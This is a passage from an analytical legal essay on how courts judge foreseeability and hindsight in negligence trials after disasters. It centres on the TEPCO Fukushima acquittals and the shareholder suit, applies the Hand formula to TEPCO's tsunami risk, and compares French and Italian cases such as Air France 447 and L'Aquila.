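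In December 2008 a seismologist who had helped prepare the Long-Term Evaluation advised TEPCO that it would need positive evidence to justify taking no action on the forecast, and suggested looking for old tsunami deposits along the coast. The prosecution similarly argued that a court should presume an official forecast reliable unless there was special reason to doubt it. The High Court rightly replied that a criminal court cannot shift the burden of proof in this way. But the seismologist was telling an operator how to treat an official warning that it could not refute. A court could adopt his advice as part of the standard of care and still require the prosecution to prove that the accused had fallen below it.

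### What the judges called hindsight

The High Court referred to hindsight openly and repeatedly. The prosecution had cited simulations in which a well-placed seawall kept out most of the water. The judges rejected this as hindsight, since TEPCO could have designed such a wall only if it had known which earthquake was coming. The prosecution also argued that the executives should have followed the engineering society's study more closely. By December 2010, it said, a diligent executive could have learned that the society had effectively settled on a model for the sea off Fukushima, and that the 13.6-metre result therefore had a sound basis. The judges said they had to exclude hindsight bias. Having done so, they saw nothing at the time that called for further inquiries, and found that the prosecution had not proved that such inquiries would have prevented the accident.

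The judges' objection to the seawall is sound. They were less convincing when they raised the same objection to the prosecution's argument that the regulator and other operators had also been too lax, calling it reasoning backwards from the result. The prosecution may have been reasoning that way, but documents from 2009 could in principle show that a regulator was lax then, whatever happened in 2011.

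The judges were not entirely consistent about later evidence either. In 2019 the earthquake body issued a new edition of the evaluation, which kept the view that a tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench. The prosecution took this as confirmation. The High Court replied that later agreement could not make the 2002 forecast better founded at the time, but it also cited the uncertainties admitted in the 2019 edition as highlighting the limits of the original. A later document that cannot strengthen the 2002 forecast should not be used to weaken it. However, the judges were answering a point the prosecution had raised, and the evidence from before 2011 was enough for their conclusion.

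### How the real tsunami entered the case

A court cannot judge avoidability wholly *ex ante*, because to decide whether a seawall would have prevented the deaths, it has to compare the wall with the tsunami that actually came. The High Court did this at length, and the actual tsunami was very different from the one calculated in 2008.

| | 2008 calculation | 11 March 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | One tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8 | Magnitude 9.0, across six zones at once |
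| Main direction of flooding | From the south side of the site | From the east, over the whole front |
| Walls needed | On the south side, with tops at 17.5 to 22 metres | Also in front of reactors 1 to 4, and rising to about 24 metres in part of the south |
| Depth of water at the turbine buildings | About 1 metre, with no defences | About 4 to 5 metres or more, even behind walls built for the 2008 calculation |

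The judges found no proof that defences based on the calculation would have worked. Watertight doors designed for a metre of water might have failed when hit by debris under four or five metres. The court could not require stronger defences either, because negligence law does not oblige anyone to prevent more than they could foresee.

Each step is reasonable, but together they made a conviction very hard to obtain. The prosecution could not prove that defences designed for the forecast tsunami would have stopped the real one, and designing for the real one would have required hindsight. A shutdown did not depend on predicting the wave's height or direction, but it was the measure for which the courts demanded the strongest foresight. The sliding scale that Okabe found in the railway decision, where weak foresight can support a light duty, did not help the prosecution because the lighter duties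 failed on avoidability.

The Supreme Court had reasoned similarly on 17 June 2022, when it rejected evacuees' claims that the state should compensate them for failing to regulate TEPCO. The majority did not decide whether the tsunami had been foreseeable. It considered what would have happened if the responsible minister had ordered TEPCO to act on the Long-Term Evaluation, and concluded that TEPCO would probably have built seawalls designed for the tsunami calculated in 2008. The real tsunami was much larger and also came from another direction, so the majority found that much the same accident would probably have happened anyway. Justice Mamoru Miura dissented because he thought TEPCO could also have made the buildings watertight, which would probably have prevented the accident.

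Causation concerns what would have happened on the day, so judging it by the real tsunami is not hindsight bias. But the answer also depends on what engineers would have built if events had gone differently, and knowledge of the disaster could distort that judgment too. Hindsight works against the accused on foreseeability, but it would help them on avoidability if it made judges feel that nothing could have stopped the tsunami. None of the courts discussed whether hindsight might help the accused in this way.

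### The shareholders' suit

On 13 July 2022, less than a month after the state-liability ruling, the Tokyo District Court reached the opposite result in the shareholders' suit and ordered the three criminal defendants and one other former director to pay TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen for its losses. The shareholders had relied on largely the same evidence as the prosecution. The court held that the directors could have recognised the danger and should have ordered tsunami defences promptly, and it found a high probability that those defences would have prevented the accident. It did not hold a fifth director liable because his failure dated only from about July 2010, when it was probably too late to prevent the accident.

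Maeda attributes the contrast to the nature of punishment, since a court may reasonably want firmer evidence before it convicts someone than before it awards damages. This fits the difference in the burden of proof, but it can't be the whole explanation, because in June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the award under the civil standard.

The civil appeal court did not require the directors to have foreseen a tsunami as large as the real one. Foreseeing any tsunami higher than the plant's ten-metre ground level was enough, because the plant had no defences against one and even a metre of extra water might cut off all its power. This seemed to help the shareholders, but the court also concluded that the directors' duty would have included shutting the plant down. The judges reasoned that a tsunami foreseeable enough to require prompt action might arrive at any moment, so running the reactors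 during years of construction would mean accepting the risk of a catastrophe in the meantime.

From this point, the civil judgment's reasoning is similar to that of the criminal judgments. The calculation also showed flooding at TEPCO's second Fukushima plant, so the judges assumed that both plants, which together produced about 23 percent of the electricity used in TEPCO's area, would have had to close. To justify closing them, the directors would have needed evidence that could persuade a wide range of people, including those most worried about the effects of a shutdown. The court thought operators should respect the Long-Term Evaluation, but did not find it strong enough to meet that standard.

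The court ruled out partial precautions as a sufficient response because the danger, if real, would have been intolerable. It also found that the evidence could not justify a shutdown, so it oddly required no precautions at all. Yet people often take a cheaper precaution while they wait to learn whether they need a more expensive one, as Japan Atomic Power did at Tokai.

The shareholders argued that TEPCO could have made the buildings watertight in about two years. The judges answered that engineers in 2008 aimed to keep water off the site altogether, and would have turned first to seawalls and breakwaters against a tsunami three to five metres above the ground. This is a serious point about normal practice at the time, but the judges' own findings weaken it a little. In February 2008 TEPCO's earthquake centre had suggested improving the seals on doors and wall openings, though for a much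 smaller tsunami. Around the time of Muto's decision that summer, his engineers wrote a paper for other operators proposing that companies carry out whatever measures they could before the engineering society finished its work.

### Justice Kusano's duty to report

When the criminal case ended in March 2025, Supreme Court Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the acquittals but suggested a different charge. He wrote that executives who close a plant on their own authority must be able to justify the decision to everyone with a stake in the company, and that the evidence against the three men did not meet that standard. Still, he thought the scale of the disaster obliged him to say what they should have done.

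Kusano's opinion, printed with the decision of the Supreme Court of Japan, starts from the regulator's powers. Under the Electricity Business Act of the time, the industry minister could order an operator to repair, alter or stop a plant that did not meet technical standards. Protection of the public therefore depended both on what TEPCO's executives chose to build and on whether the government had the facts it needed to use this power. Kusano considered providing those facts the executives' most urgent task.

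Kusano found that TEPCO had a duty to report the 2008 calculation promptly, for three reasons. The Long-Term Evaluation came from an official body and deserved serious attention even though experts disagreed about it. The regulator had already told TEPCO to reassess its plants and report the results. And a tsunami of 15.7 metres could do great damage to the site. Kusano described the calculation as a correct application of the engineering society's method to the forecast, whereas the High Court had considered it an unsound mixture of two methods. TEPCO received the calculation by about April 2008 and reported it on 7 March 2011, so in his view the company neglected this duty for more than two years and ten months.

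Kusano then considered whether a prompt report could have prevented the deaths and injuries. The law required each reactor to stop for inspection at least every 13 months, and an inspection could not end until the plant met the technical standards. If the minister had ordered TEPCO to protect the plant against the calculated tsunami, every reactor on the ten-metre ground would have stopped for inspection within 13 months and stayed shut while the work went on. On this reasoning, an order made by about February 2010 would have been early enough. The new defences would not have been ready by March 2011, but he thought reactors already shut down might have lost all power without causing the same harm.

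Kusano acknowledged a gap in this argument, since a court would have to consider carefully whether the government would have issued the order without delay and whether it should have. The regulator's record gives some reason to doubt this, because the official handling TEPCO's recheck did not think the recheck had to include the Long-Term Evaluation. But the regulator had not seen what the forecast meant for Fukushima Daiichi when it classed the revised edition as reference information in 2009. There is also a technical doubt, because the prosecution itself had said that a shutdown was certain to prevent the accident only if the vessels were full of water. Kusano claimed only that the harm might have been avoidable, and a conviction would have required proof that it was.

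The duty to report nevertheless avoids many of the problems that defeated the actual charge. An executive can report a calculation without believing it, and reporting is very little burden compared with closing a plant, so less foresight is needed to justify the duty. The duty also avoids hindsight, because it rests on what TEPCO knew in 2008 and on an instruction the regulator had given in 2006. Nobody tested the idea at trial, because the prosecution had not charged a failure to report, and Kusano accepted that the lower courts had no obligation to suggest that it should.

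## Small probabilities, very large harms and the foreseeability threshold

The TEPCO courts required a danger to be more foreseeable when the precaution against it was more burdensome, but it is less clear how the size of the possible harm affected their decisions. They asked whether there was a realistic possibility of a tsunami higher than ten metres. Taken literally, that test requires as much evidence for a flood that would melt three reactors as for one that would ruin a warehouse.

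### Two tests of a risk

Under a threshold test, the harm must have been probable enough for a careful person to take it seriously. Below that level of probability there is no duty to act, however many people might die. A cost-benefit test instead depends on whether a precaution would have cost less than the loss it could be expected to prevent.

The best-known cost-benefit test is the Hand formula, used in the Duluth drawbridge experiment. It compares the cost of a precaution (*B*) with the probability of the harm (*P*) multiplied by the loss (*L*). Judge Learned Hand set it out in 1947, in a civil case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away.

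Omitting the precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, or equivalently if *P* > *B* ÷ *L*. The formula therefore sets a threshold for probability that, unlike a fixed one, falls as the possible loss grows. At Duluth, where the possible loss was $1 million, the threshold was 10 percent a year. If the flood could have done $1 billion of damage, the city would have had to hire the bridge operator for any annual risk above 1 in 10,000.

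Strictly, *P* × *L* should count only the loss that the precaution would prevent. A wall that halves the chance of a flood is worth half as much as one that eliminates it.

### The probabilities TEPCO had

The Tokyo High Court's criminal judgment contains enough figures to apply the Hand formula roughly to TEPCO, though none of the Japanese courts did so. At the June 2008 meeting, Muto's staff told him the results of a hazard curve for reactor 6, which gives the annual probability of a tsunami exceeding each height. On that curve, the yearly chance of a tsunami above ten metres was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The chance of one above 13 metres, the height of the ground under reactor 6, was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

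These figures already accounted for the dispute over the Long-Term Evaluation. To build such a curve, analysts calculate the hazard under each competing view, then combine the results, weighting each view by its credibility. The weights for this curve came from the seismologists' average answers in the 2004 survey, which gave the Long-Term Evaluation's view a weight of about 0.6.

The Long-Term Evaluation also gave a much higher rate for the earthquakes themselves, roughly one every 133 years along the whole zone. Each would rupture about 200 kilometres, a quarter of the zone, so any particular 200-kilometre stretch would rupture on average about once every 530 years.

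### A rough calculation

One available figure for the loss is the 13.321 trillion yen that the Tokyo District Court awarded in the shareholders' suit, although the civil appeal court later cancelled the award. Muto's staff told him in July 2008 that one precaution, building an offshore breakwater and extending the existing one, would cost several tens of billions of yen. The table shows what complete protection would have been worth at three probabilities. The last column assumes that the plant would have run for another 20 years and ignores interest.

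| Yearly probability of the loss | Expected loss per year | Expected loss over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (low end of the briefing) | 0.13 billion yen | 2.7 billion yen |
| 1 in 10,000 (high end of the briefing) | 1.3 billion yen | 27 billion yen |
| 1 in 530 (if every such earthquake flooded the site) | 25 billion yen | 500 billion yen |

At a probability of 1 in 100,000, the breakwater would have cost far more than it was worth. At 1 in 10,000, the benefit of a breakwater costing 30 billion yen would have been slightly less than its cost, and at 1 in 530 the benefit would have been many times the cost.

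A 30-billion-yen breakwater breaks even at an annual probability of about 1 in 8,900. Few people would call something that unlikely a realistic possibility in everyday speech, but under the Hand formula any higher probability would have been enough to make failing to build the breakwater negligent.

### What the figures leave out

The 530-year figure is a rate of earthquakes, not floods. The 15.7-metre result was a worst case, and a more typical earthquake of the same kind would have produced a lower tsunami, perhaps below ten metres. The flood rate implied by the Long-Term Evaluation was therefore probably lower than 1 in 530, but these figures do not show how much lower.

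The breakwater was also a poor precaution. Muto's staff expected it to lower the water by only one or two metres at the cooling pumps, which stood beside the sea on ground four metres above sea level. Nobody showed that it would have kept the calculated tsunami away from the reactor buildings, so only part of the expected loss should count as its benefit in the formula. Some people objected that it would redirect the tsunami towards neighbouring communities, and any damage there should count as a cost of the precaution. The breakwater could not have been ready by March 2011, which matters for whether the accident was avoidable but not for whether ordering it in 2008 would have been sensible.

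The court calculated the loss from the accident that happened, so it is an *ex post* figure. A proper estimate made in 2008 would have covered a range of accidents, some milder and some much worse. The award also included only TEPCO's own losses, so deaths, illness and abandoned homes counted only to the extent that the company had to pay for them.

Adding the 44 deaths in the indictment would raise the total loss by only about 0.3 percent, even at a generous one billion yen per death. But if a criminal court counted only those deaths, because the offence concerns death and injury, the expected loss at an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 would be 4.4 million yen a year, which could not justify a breakwater. A worse accident might have killed many more people, so 44 is not the right number to use *ex ante* either. Still, most of the expected loss in the formula comes from ruined reactors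 and contaminated land, and a criminal court would have to decide whether such losses can support a duty to protect life.

Multiplying probability by harm may also understate the case for precaution. It treats one loss of 13 trillion yen as equal to 13,000 separate losses of a billion yen, although most people would pay more to avoid the single catastrophe.

The choice of precaution matters as much as the choice of test. The criminal courts were considering a shutdown, and replacing the whole plant's output would presumably have cost much more than 25 billion yen a year. Even the highest probability in the table might therefore not have justified one on financial grounds. The Hand formula would have helped the prosecution more if the courts had been considering cheap measures. Even at a probability of 1 in 100,000, complete protection for 20 years was worth 2.7 billion yen, which might have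 covered the cost of some watertight doors.

### How much weight to give a disputed forecast

TEPCO's analysts gave the Long-Term Evaluation partial weight in their calculations. The Tokyo High Court instead decided first whether the executives had to accept this forecast as a basis for foreseeing a tsunami. The prosecution had not proved that they had to, so the judges held that hazard figures derived from the forecast could not support a very strict safety duty.

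How a court treats an uncertain forecast can decide a case. Suppose a forecast, if correct, means that a plant faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of flooding each year, and a careful engineer thinks it 20 percent likely to be correct. Ignoring any other source of flooding, the overall chance is 1 in 5,000 a year. If a flood would cause a loss of 13.3 trillion yen, preventing it is worth about 2.7 billion yen a year. A court that sets the forecast aside as unproven would put that value at zero.

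Partial weights give a usable number, but it may not be stable. An analysis that TEPCO received in December 2004 put the chance of a tsunami above ten metres at reactors 1 to 4 slightly below 1 in 100,000 a year. A later analysis put it slightly below 1 in 10,000 a year at reactor 4. The weight on tsunami earthquakes occurring anywhere along the trench had risen only from 0.5 to 0.6, so most of this roughly tenfold increase must have come from other changes in the analysis. TEPCO received the later report on 28 March 2011, 17 days after the disaster. The judges found no proof that its results had reached the executives beforehand, and were right not to use it against them.

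A court can therefore exclude hindsight entirely and still find either negligence or no negligence. If it uses a threshold test and finds the forecast too weakly supported, it will find no negligence. If it uses the Hand formula and takes the 530-year rate as a flood rate, failing to build an effective defence will look plainly negligent. If it uses the same formula with the 2004 analysis, an expensive defence will look unnecessary. The probabilities in all three cases were available before the earthquake, and a court could use a loss estimate made at that time instead of the award.

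### How Japanese courts weigh the gravity of harm

In his commentary on the High Court's ruling, Maeda describes Japanese judges as weighing the gravity and foreseeability of the harm, and the public's demand for precaution, against the value of the activity. He calls this the principle of proportionality. Like the Hand formula, it lets a grave harm make up for a low probability, but judges put no numbers into it, and the balance shifts with public attitudes.

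Maeda illustrates the shift with the history of negligence in post-war Japan. Legal scholars at first favoured lenient duties because they valued economic growth and motor traffic. From about 1965, pollution offences turned opinion towards wider liability. The Morinaga case both reflected and encouraged this change. It concerned powdered milk that killed or injured many infants because an additive was contaminated with arsenic. In 1963 the Tokushima District Court found the factory's managers not negligent, partly because they could trust the chemical supplier. In 1966 the Takamatsu High Court reasoned that anyone who puts into food a chemical made for another purpose should feel some unease, and that this unease was the foresight the law required.

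The Supreme Court said in 1969 that the High Court had not dropped the foreseeability requirement, because that court had found that the managers could foresee a chemical high in arsenic getting in. The stricter result makes sense when cost is weighed against harm, since babies would drink the milk and checking a delivery costs far less than closing a power station.

By the same reasoning, the gravity of a nuclear accident should have counted heavily against TEPCO. Maeda agrees that gravity should be weighed, but he also weighs the danger to local people of losing their electricity. He says science alone cannot determine how probable a harm must be before somebody has a duty to prevent it, because that is a value judgment. He is right, but a value judgment can still be explicit. Because the courts put no number on a "realistic possibility", nobody can check whether the gravity of the harm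 lowered the probability they required, or by how much.

In the shareholders' suit, the severity of the possible harm made the directors' duty harder to prove. Greens Japan (2025), a political party that protested against the appeal ruling, quotes the judges as writing that a nuclear accident could lead to the collapse of the country. Because the judges thought only a shutdown would be an adequate response to such a grave danger, they required stronger evidence of the danger. Under the Hand formula, by contrast, a greater possible harm lowers the required probability.

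The trial court in the same suit had avoided this result by requiring less of the directors. According to Maeda, it ruled that they should promptly have ordered minimum stopgap measures to prevent a severe accident such as a loss of all power. He considers this the main difference from the criminal judgments.

### The demand for near-absolute safety

The appointed prosecutors did not want the company's burdens to offset the danger. They argued that reactor law and its guidelines required that a plant never release radioactive material in any natural disaster that the latest science could reasonably predict. They cited the Ikata nuclear plant ruling, in which the Supreme Court said that licensing standards exist so that a serious disaster will not happen even in the remotest case. They considered the 2004 figure of slightly below 1 in 100,000 too high for engineers to ignore, and said that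 TEPCO should clearly have started work on defences once it had that result.

Even this standard had a threshold, because "never" applied only to disasters that science could reasonably predict. The parties still disagreed about whether the Long-Term Evaluation made a large tsunami off Fukushima reasonably predictable. The Tokyo High Court similarly replied that the trial judges had accepted the need for a very high level of safety and had mainly been deciding which dangers it had to cover.

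The High Court also compared the 2004 figure with targets that an expert panel had proposed to Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission in 2006. Under these targets, damage to a reactor core should happen no more than about once in 10,000 years, and failure of the containment, the structure meant to hold radioactive material in, no more than about once in 100,000 years. The judges accepted that water above the ten-metre ground might lead directly to either event, because the plant's safety depended on a dry site. But the 2004 figure was slightly below both targets, and the judges took this as a further reason not to require a shutdown.

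That comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because the judges had already criticised the 2004 analysis as falling well short of American practice. That made it weak evidence of safety as well as of danger. Its result also only just met the containment target. If that target covered failures from every cause, tsunamis alone would have used up almost all of it. The range Muto heard in June 2008 was worse, running from the target to ten times the target. When judges ask what an executive should have foreseen, the range he was given deserves at least as much attention as the 2004 figure. The judges may have preferred the 2004 figure because it concerned reactors 1 to 4, while the briefing used the curve for reactor 6.

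Maeda rejects the prosecution's argument because he thinks the law has to reconcile the public's different expectations. People who want a power station to be completely safe may also want it to keep running.

### Why criminal law keeps a threshold

One reason for a threshold is the burden of proof, which Maeda agrees the prosecution did not meet for the Long-Term Evaluation. But the prosecution does not always have to prove a forecast correct, or even probably correct. It could instead try to prove beyond reasonable doubt that any careful operator in 2008 would have given the forecast substantial weight, and that this weight was enough to require a particular precaution.

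A second reason is that people need to know when their duties begin. If the possible loss is large enough, the Hand formula can create a duty at almost any probability above zero. Nobody can estimate very small probabilities reliably, as the tenfold change in TEPCO's figures shows. A critic could then make almost any precaution compulsory by describing a terrible enough accident. A manager could not tell which of many speculative warnings might later support a prosecution.

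Maeda objects similarly to one reading of the vague-danger theory, under which a plant must close whenever an expert points to even a slight danger. He says this reading hardly differs from believing that more punishment is always better. He is nearly as critical of people who want to limit negligence only because criminal law ought to be restrained. In his view, both sides state a preference instead of weighing the considerations in the case.

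A precaution can create its own risks, such as a power shortage, but these are a weaker reason for a fixed threshold because a cost-benefit test can include them in *B*. They also do not explain why an inexpensive measure should require strong evidence.

A threshold also has a serious weakness when a company receives many warnings. Suppose a company knows of 200 unrelated ways in which its plants might cause a catastrophe, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. Each may be too remote to create a duty, but the chance that at least one will happen within 20 years is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(200 × 20), or about 33 percent. The managers could dismiss all 200 warnings, and so accept that combined risk, without committing a crime. At a later trial, the court would examine the one warning that came true, and could correctly find that it had looked remote.

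## Ex ante judgment in disaster trials outside Japan

Courts in France and Italy have convicted defendants even when judging the risk as it appeared before the disaster, in some cases because smaller incidents had already revealed the danger or someone had pointed it out in writing. Two Paris courts examined what Airbus and Air France knew before an airliner crashed in 2009 and reached opposite verdicts.

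### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked its pitot tubes, the outside probes that measure airspeed. Alarms sounded, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots put the aircraft into a climb that made it stall, according to ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026).

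Prosecutors charged the two companies with involuntary manslaughter, and judges disagreed about the case for years. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, appeal judges sent it to trial in 2021, and the trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023. The Paris Court of Appeal convicted them on 21 May 2026. Swissinfo's *Airbus et Air France condamnés en appel pour le crash du Rio-Paris* reports that prosecutors also changed position, asking for an acquittal at the first trial and a conviction on appeal. The convictions are not final, because both companies have said they will appeal to France's highest court, the Cour de cassation. Airbus (2026) objects that the ruling contradicts the conclusions of the 2019 dismissal.

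The 2023 acquittal was mainly about causation, not foreseeability. *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the trial court found errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash. The appeal judges disagreed about the link. According to the summary of their judgment in Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris*, they applied earlier rulings that any fault that contributed to a death can support a conviction, even if it was not the only cause. Both courts therefore thought the companies had been careless before the June 2009 crash.

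By the day of the crash, Airbus knew of 20 incidents in which probes had iced up at high altitude, and Boursorama reports that such incidents were becoming more frequent. Air France crews had experienced them in 2008 and 2009. WTOP News' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that the Associated Press found Airbus had known of trouble with this type of probe since at least 2002.

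The appeal court published a list of the faults it found, the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026).

| Company | Fault | Main support given in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus | No cockpit message explaining the cause of the failure | Earlier incidents involving all three probes |
| Airbus | No stall recovery procedure introduced before the accident | The state of this aircraft in its stall, and experts' view that it was still recoverable at 35,000 feet |
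| Airbus | Rating the failure "major" when it should have been "hazardous" | The higher rating would have allowed the aircraft to be grounded |
| Airbus | Delay in informing airlines | Airbus had adequate means of telling them |
| Air France | Missing or unsuitable pilot training | The situation this crew met |
| Air France | Too little attention to its own crews' experience | Recurring incidents in 2008 and 2009 |

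For these faults, the Paris judges asked whether the companies had prepared crews for a failure that was already happening across the fleet, not whether they could have predicted which flight would meet the ice. The judges in the JR West case, by contrast, required foresight of a derailment at one particular curve. The Paris judges still set a demanding standard for preparation, holding that anticipating risk must be a permanent concern in air transport.

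The list does not include hindsight. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, called the crash "a disaster waiting to happen", but many accidents look that way afterwards. A better test is whether each criticism would still be fair if flight 447 had landed safely. Airbus's delay in informing airlines and Air France's poor handling of its crews' reports would still deserve criticism, because the incidents behind both occurred before the crash.

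The fault concerning stall recovery is harder to defend on the reasons in the list. The judges pointed out that the aircraft reached an extreme angle of 41.5 degrees to the oncoming air at less than 60 knots, and that a recovery procedure would have helped the crew. This is relevant to whether the accident could have been avoided, but it does not show that Airbus should have introduced the procedure earlier. The training fault has a similar weakness. Air France could foresee that probes would ice up again, but the judges measured its training against the confusing combination of failures this crew faced, parts of which may have become clear only after the accident.

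A series of icing incidents without a crash is only limited evidence that Airbus's planes were safe, because a serious danger could produce the same record. If each incident had, say, a 5 percent chance of ending in a crash, the chance of getting through 20 of them safely would be 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. The chance of at least one crash in the next 20 would be about 64 percent. The 5 percent is invented, but an engineer could have done this calculation with a range of figures before June 2009 without first settling a scientific dispute. TEPCO's executives, by contrast, had a disputed forecast of an earthquake that nobody had recorded off Fukushima.

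Causation is the weaker part of the conviction. The appeal judges held that each fault had contributed "indirectly but certainly" to the deaths. They could be certain of this only if they believed that better informed and better trained pilots would have reacted correctly in a frightening emergency. Airbus's representative argued at trial that human factors had been decisive. The judges answered that the pilots had misunderstood the situation because nobody had told them enough about it.

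That answer is plausible, but the judges built a clear causal story by linking decisions made in different offices over several years, and such stories tend to strengthen hindsight bias. The courts in the TEPCO case faced similar uncertainty about whether tsunami defences would have worked, and resolved it in favour of the accused.

### The L'Aquila earthquake

The L'Aquila trial concerned what experts had told the public, not a failure of technology. Small tremors shook the Italian city for months in early 2009, and a laboratory technician used readings of radon gas from the ground to predict a large earthquake. Six scientists and a government official met on 31 March to assess the danger. Six days later, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people.

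Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven of manslaughter in October 2012 and sentenced them to six years each, which Physics World notes was two years more than the prosecutors had requested. According to Physics Today's *Judge explains verdict in L'Aquila earthquake trial* (2013), Billi accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, but held that the seven had ignored relevant studies and taken part in a "media operation" to calm the public. He thought this led many residents to stay indoors when they would normally have gone outside after a tremor.

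Billi could also point to a task the government had set before the earthquake. *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* quotes the official letter that called the meeting and asked for an objective evaluation of the tremors and advice on how to warn the population. On this view, the experts had failed at the task on 31 March, regardless of what happened afterwards.

Three appeal judges rejected most of this in November 2014. They cleared the six scientists and called Billi's judgment "uncertain and fallacious", Motherboard reports. They also cut the sentence of the official, Bernardo De Bernardinis, former deputy head of the civil protection agency, to two years. In November 2015 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, confirmed that the crime did not exist for the six, according to *Verdict of the Supreme Court*, a statement from Italy's national geophysics institute,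 INGV. But the court upheld De Bernardinis's conviction.

De Bernardinis told the public more than the science supported. Science Chronicle (2016) writes that at the meeting the scientists had clearly raised the possibility of a major earthquake, without claiming it was certain. De Bernardinis told a journalist that the tremors were releasing energy, and reassured people that there was "no danger". Most earthquake scientists reject the idea that small tremors make a large earthquake less likely by releasing energy. His statement was therefore wrong when he made it, whether or not an earthquake followed.

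Motherboard also reports that the scientists failed to object when somebody raised the same idea at the meeting, which weakens the contrast with them. Still, keeping quiet in a meeting is very different from telling frightened residents not to worry.

Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that the appeal judges convicted De Bernardinis over 13 victims and acquitted him over 16 others. Presumably they asked which victims had stayed at home because of what he said. A court cannot answer that from records made before the earthquake, and relatives who remember why someone stayed indoors already know that the person died.

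Billi's judgment shows why a court's use of *ex ante* reasoning does not guarantee that it avoided bias. He conceded that the earthquake was unpredictable, and he judged the experts by studies and instructions that existed beforehand. Even so, he may have thought their analysis more obviously inadequate than it would have seemed on 31 March. Through outcome bias, a judge can think less of the work of the accused because a disaster followed, even without saying that they should have foreseen it.

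### Convictions of Italian managers

Italian courts have also convicted senior managers after technological disasters. On 29 June 2009, a freight train carrying liquefied petroleum gas derailed at Viareggio station, and the escaping gas caught fire and killed 32 people. Mauro Moretti, the former head of the state railway group, was sentenced to five years in prison. His sentence and the convictions of ten other managers became final in June 2026 (il Giornale, *Strage di Viareggio, Moretti in carcere*).

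In the last appeal, the Florence judges wrote that economic activity deserves protection, but that protecting people's lives comes first. Controradio's *Strage di Viareggio*, which quotes the passage, explains that the Court of Cassation had sent the case back only to reconsider the sentences. Guilt was already settled, so the passage does not show how much foresight the judges had required of a railway executive. It does suggest that they gave economic activity less weight than the TEPCO judges did when considering the consequences of closing a power station.

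The Morandi bridge case is still harder to use. Part of the motorway bridge in Genoa collapsed on 14 August 2018, killing 43 people. On 16 July 2026 the Genoa court convicted 32 of the 57 accused. It acquitted 24 others of the charges connected with the collapse and closed the case against one who had died, according to Savonanews' *Ponte Morandi, tutti i dettagli della sentenza* (2026). Giovanni Castellucci, the former chief executive of the motorway operator, received 12 years, and the former ministry official responsible for supervising motorway concessions received five.

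The prosecution argued that people had long known of the bridge's decay and had not repaired it adequately. Sanremonews' *Crollo del ponte Morandi, condannato a 12 anni l'ex ad di Aspi* (2026) reports that Castellucci's lawyers stressed how many people and technical specialisms the decisions involved. After the verdict, one of them complained that the court had looked for a culprit rather than a fault, which is close to an accusation of outcome bias. Nobody can test that complaint until the judges file their reasons, which l'Adige's *Ponte Morandi, a gennaio 2027 il deposito delle motivazioni della sentenza* reports are due by 12 January 2027.

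The court's reasoning is clearer in the case of a much smaller accident. In April 2021 a man leaned back against the metal railing of a footbridge over Milan's Martesana canal. The railing gave way and he fell about four metres to his death. A judge later convicted the head of the city's bridges unit and two of its technicians of negligent manslaughter, with sentences of up to 13 months. According to il Giornale's *Passerella sulla Martesana*, which summarises her reasons, an inspector had emailed photographs of the handrail and described its condition as terrible, mainly because of corrosion, but the unit had done nothing.

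The judge acknowledged that the unit had only four people to check more than 500 structures. But the email made it difficult for the officials to argue, as JR West's presidents did, that nothing distinguished this structure from the others. The judge also observed that closing the footbridge would have cost nothing, and closing it would have prevented the fall no matter how the railing failed. The defence lawyers have announced an appeal.

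### Features that go with conviction

The table leaves out Viareggio and the Morandi bridge, and treats De Bernardinis separately from the scientists because the courts did.

| Accused | Earlier events | Specific warning | Main measure at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus and Air France | 20 icing incidents known to Airbus | Crews' reports of icing | Informing airlines, training pilots | Convicted on appeal; not final |
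| De Bernardinis | Months of tremors | None that was reliable | Not making a false reassurance | Convicted over 13 deaths |
| Six L'Aquila scientists | The same tremors | None that was reliable | A fuller and clearer assessment | Acquitted |
| Milan bridge officials | Visible corrosion | Email with photographs | Closing a footbridge | Convicted; appeal announced |
| JR West executives | One similar derailment elsewhere | None about this curve | One automatic train stop | Acquitted |
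| TEPCO executives | No such earthquake recorded off Fukushima | A disputed forecast and a calculation for the plant | Shutting the plant | Acquitted |

Six cases chosen because they are well known or have readable reasons cannot show how often courts convict or how much any feature affects the verdict. Chance patterns are also easy to find in so few cases. If someone tried 20 unrelated features, each as likely to be present as absent in any case, the chance that at least one would be present in every conviction and absent from every acquittal would be 1 − (63/64)^20, or about 27 percent. The features are more useful as clues to how judges reason.

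Earlier incidents help a prosecutor most when they involve the same failure as the disaster. Each blocked probe before June 2009 involved the fault that began the accident on flight 447, so judges could ask what the companies had done after the fifth or the tenth. The L'Aquila tremors were far more conspicuous than a few reports from airline crews, but nobody could reliably use them to predict the large earthquake.

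The TEPCO acquittals show that a specific warning does not guarantee a conviction, and the JR West acquittals show that the availability of a cheap precaution does not either. The Milan officials had both a warning about the right handrail and a precaution that cost nothing. Airbus and Air France were in a similar position, since telling airlines about a recurring failure is a modest step compared with grounding a fleet. A duty to tell them is light enough to fit Okabe's sliding scale, and it resembles the duty to report that Justice Kusano described in the TEPCO case.

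De Bernardinis's case fits this pattern poorly because he had no reliable warning of the earthquake and the courts held him responsible for something he said. The prosecution had to prove only that he should not have told people the earthquake wouldn't happen, not that he could have foreseen it.

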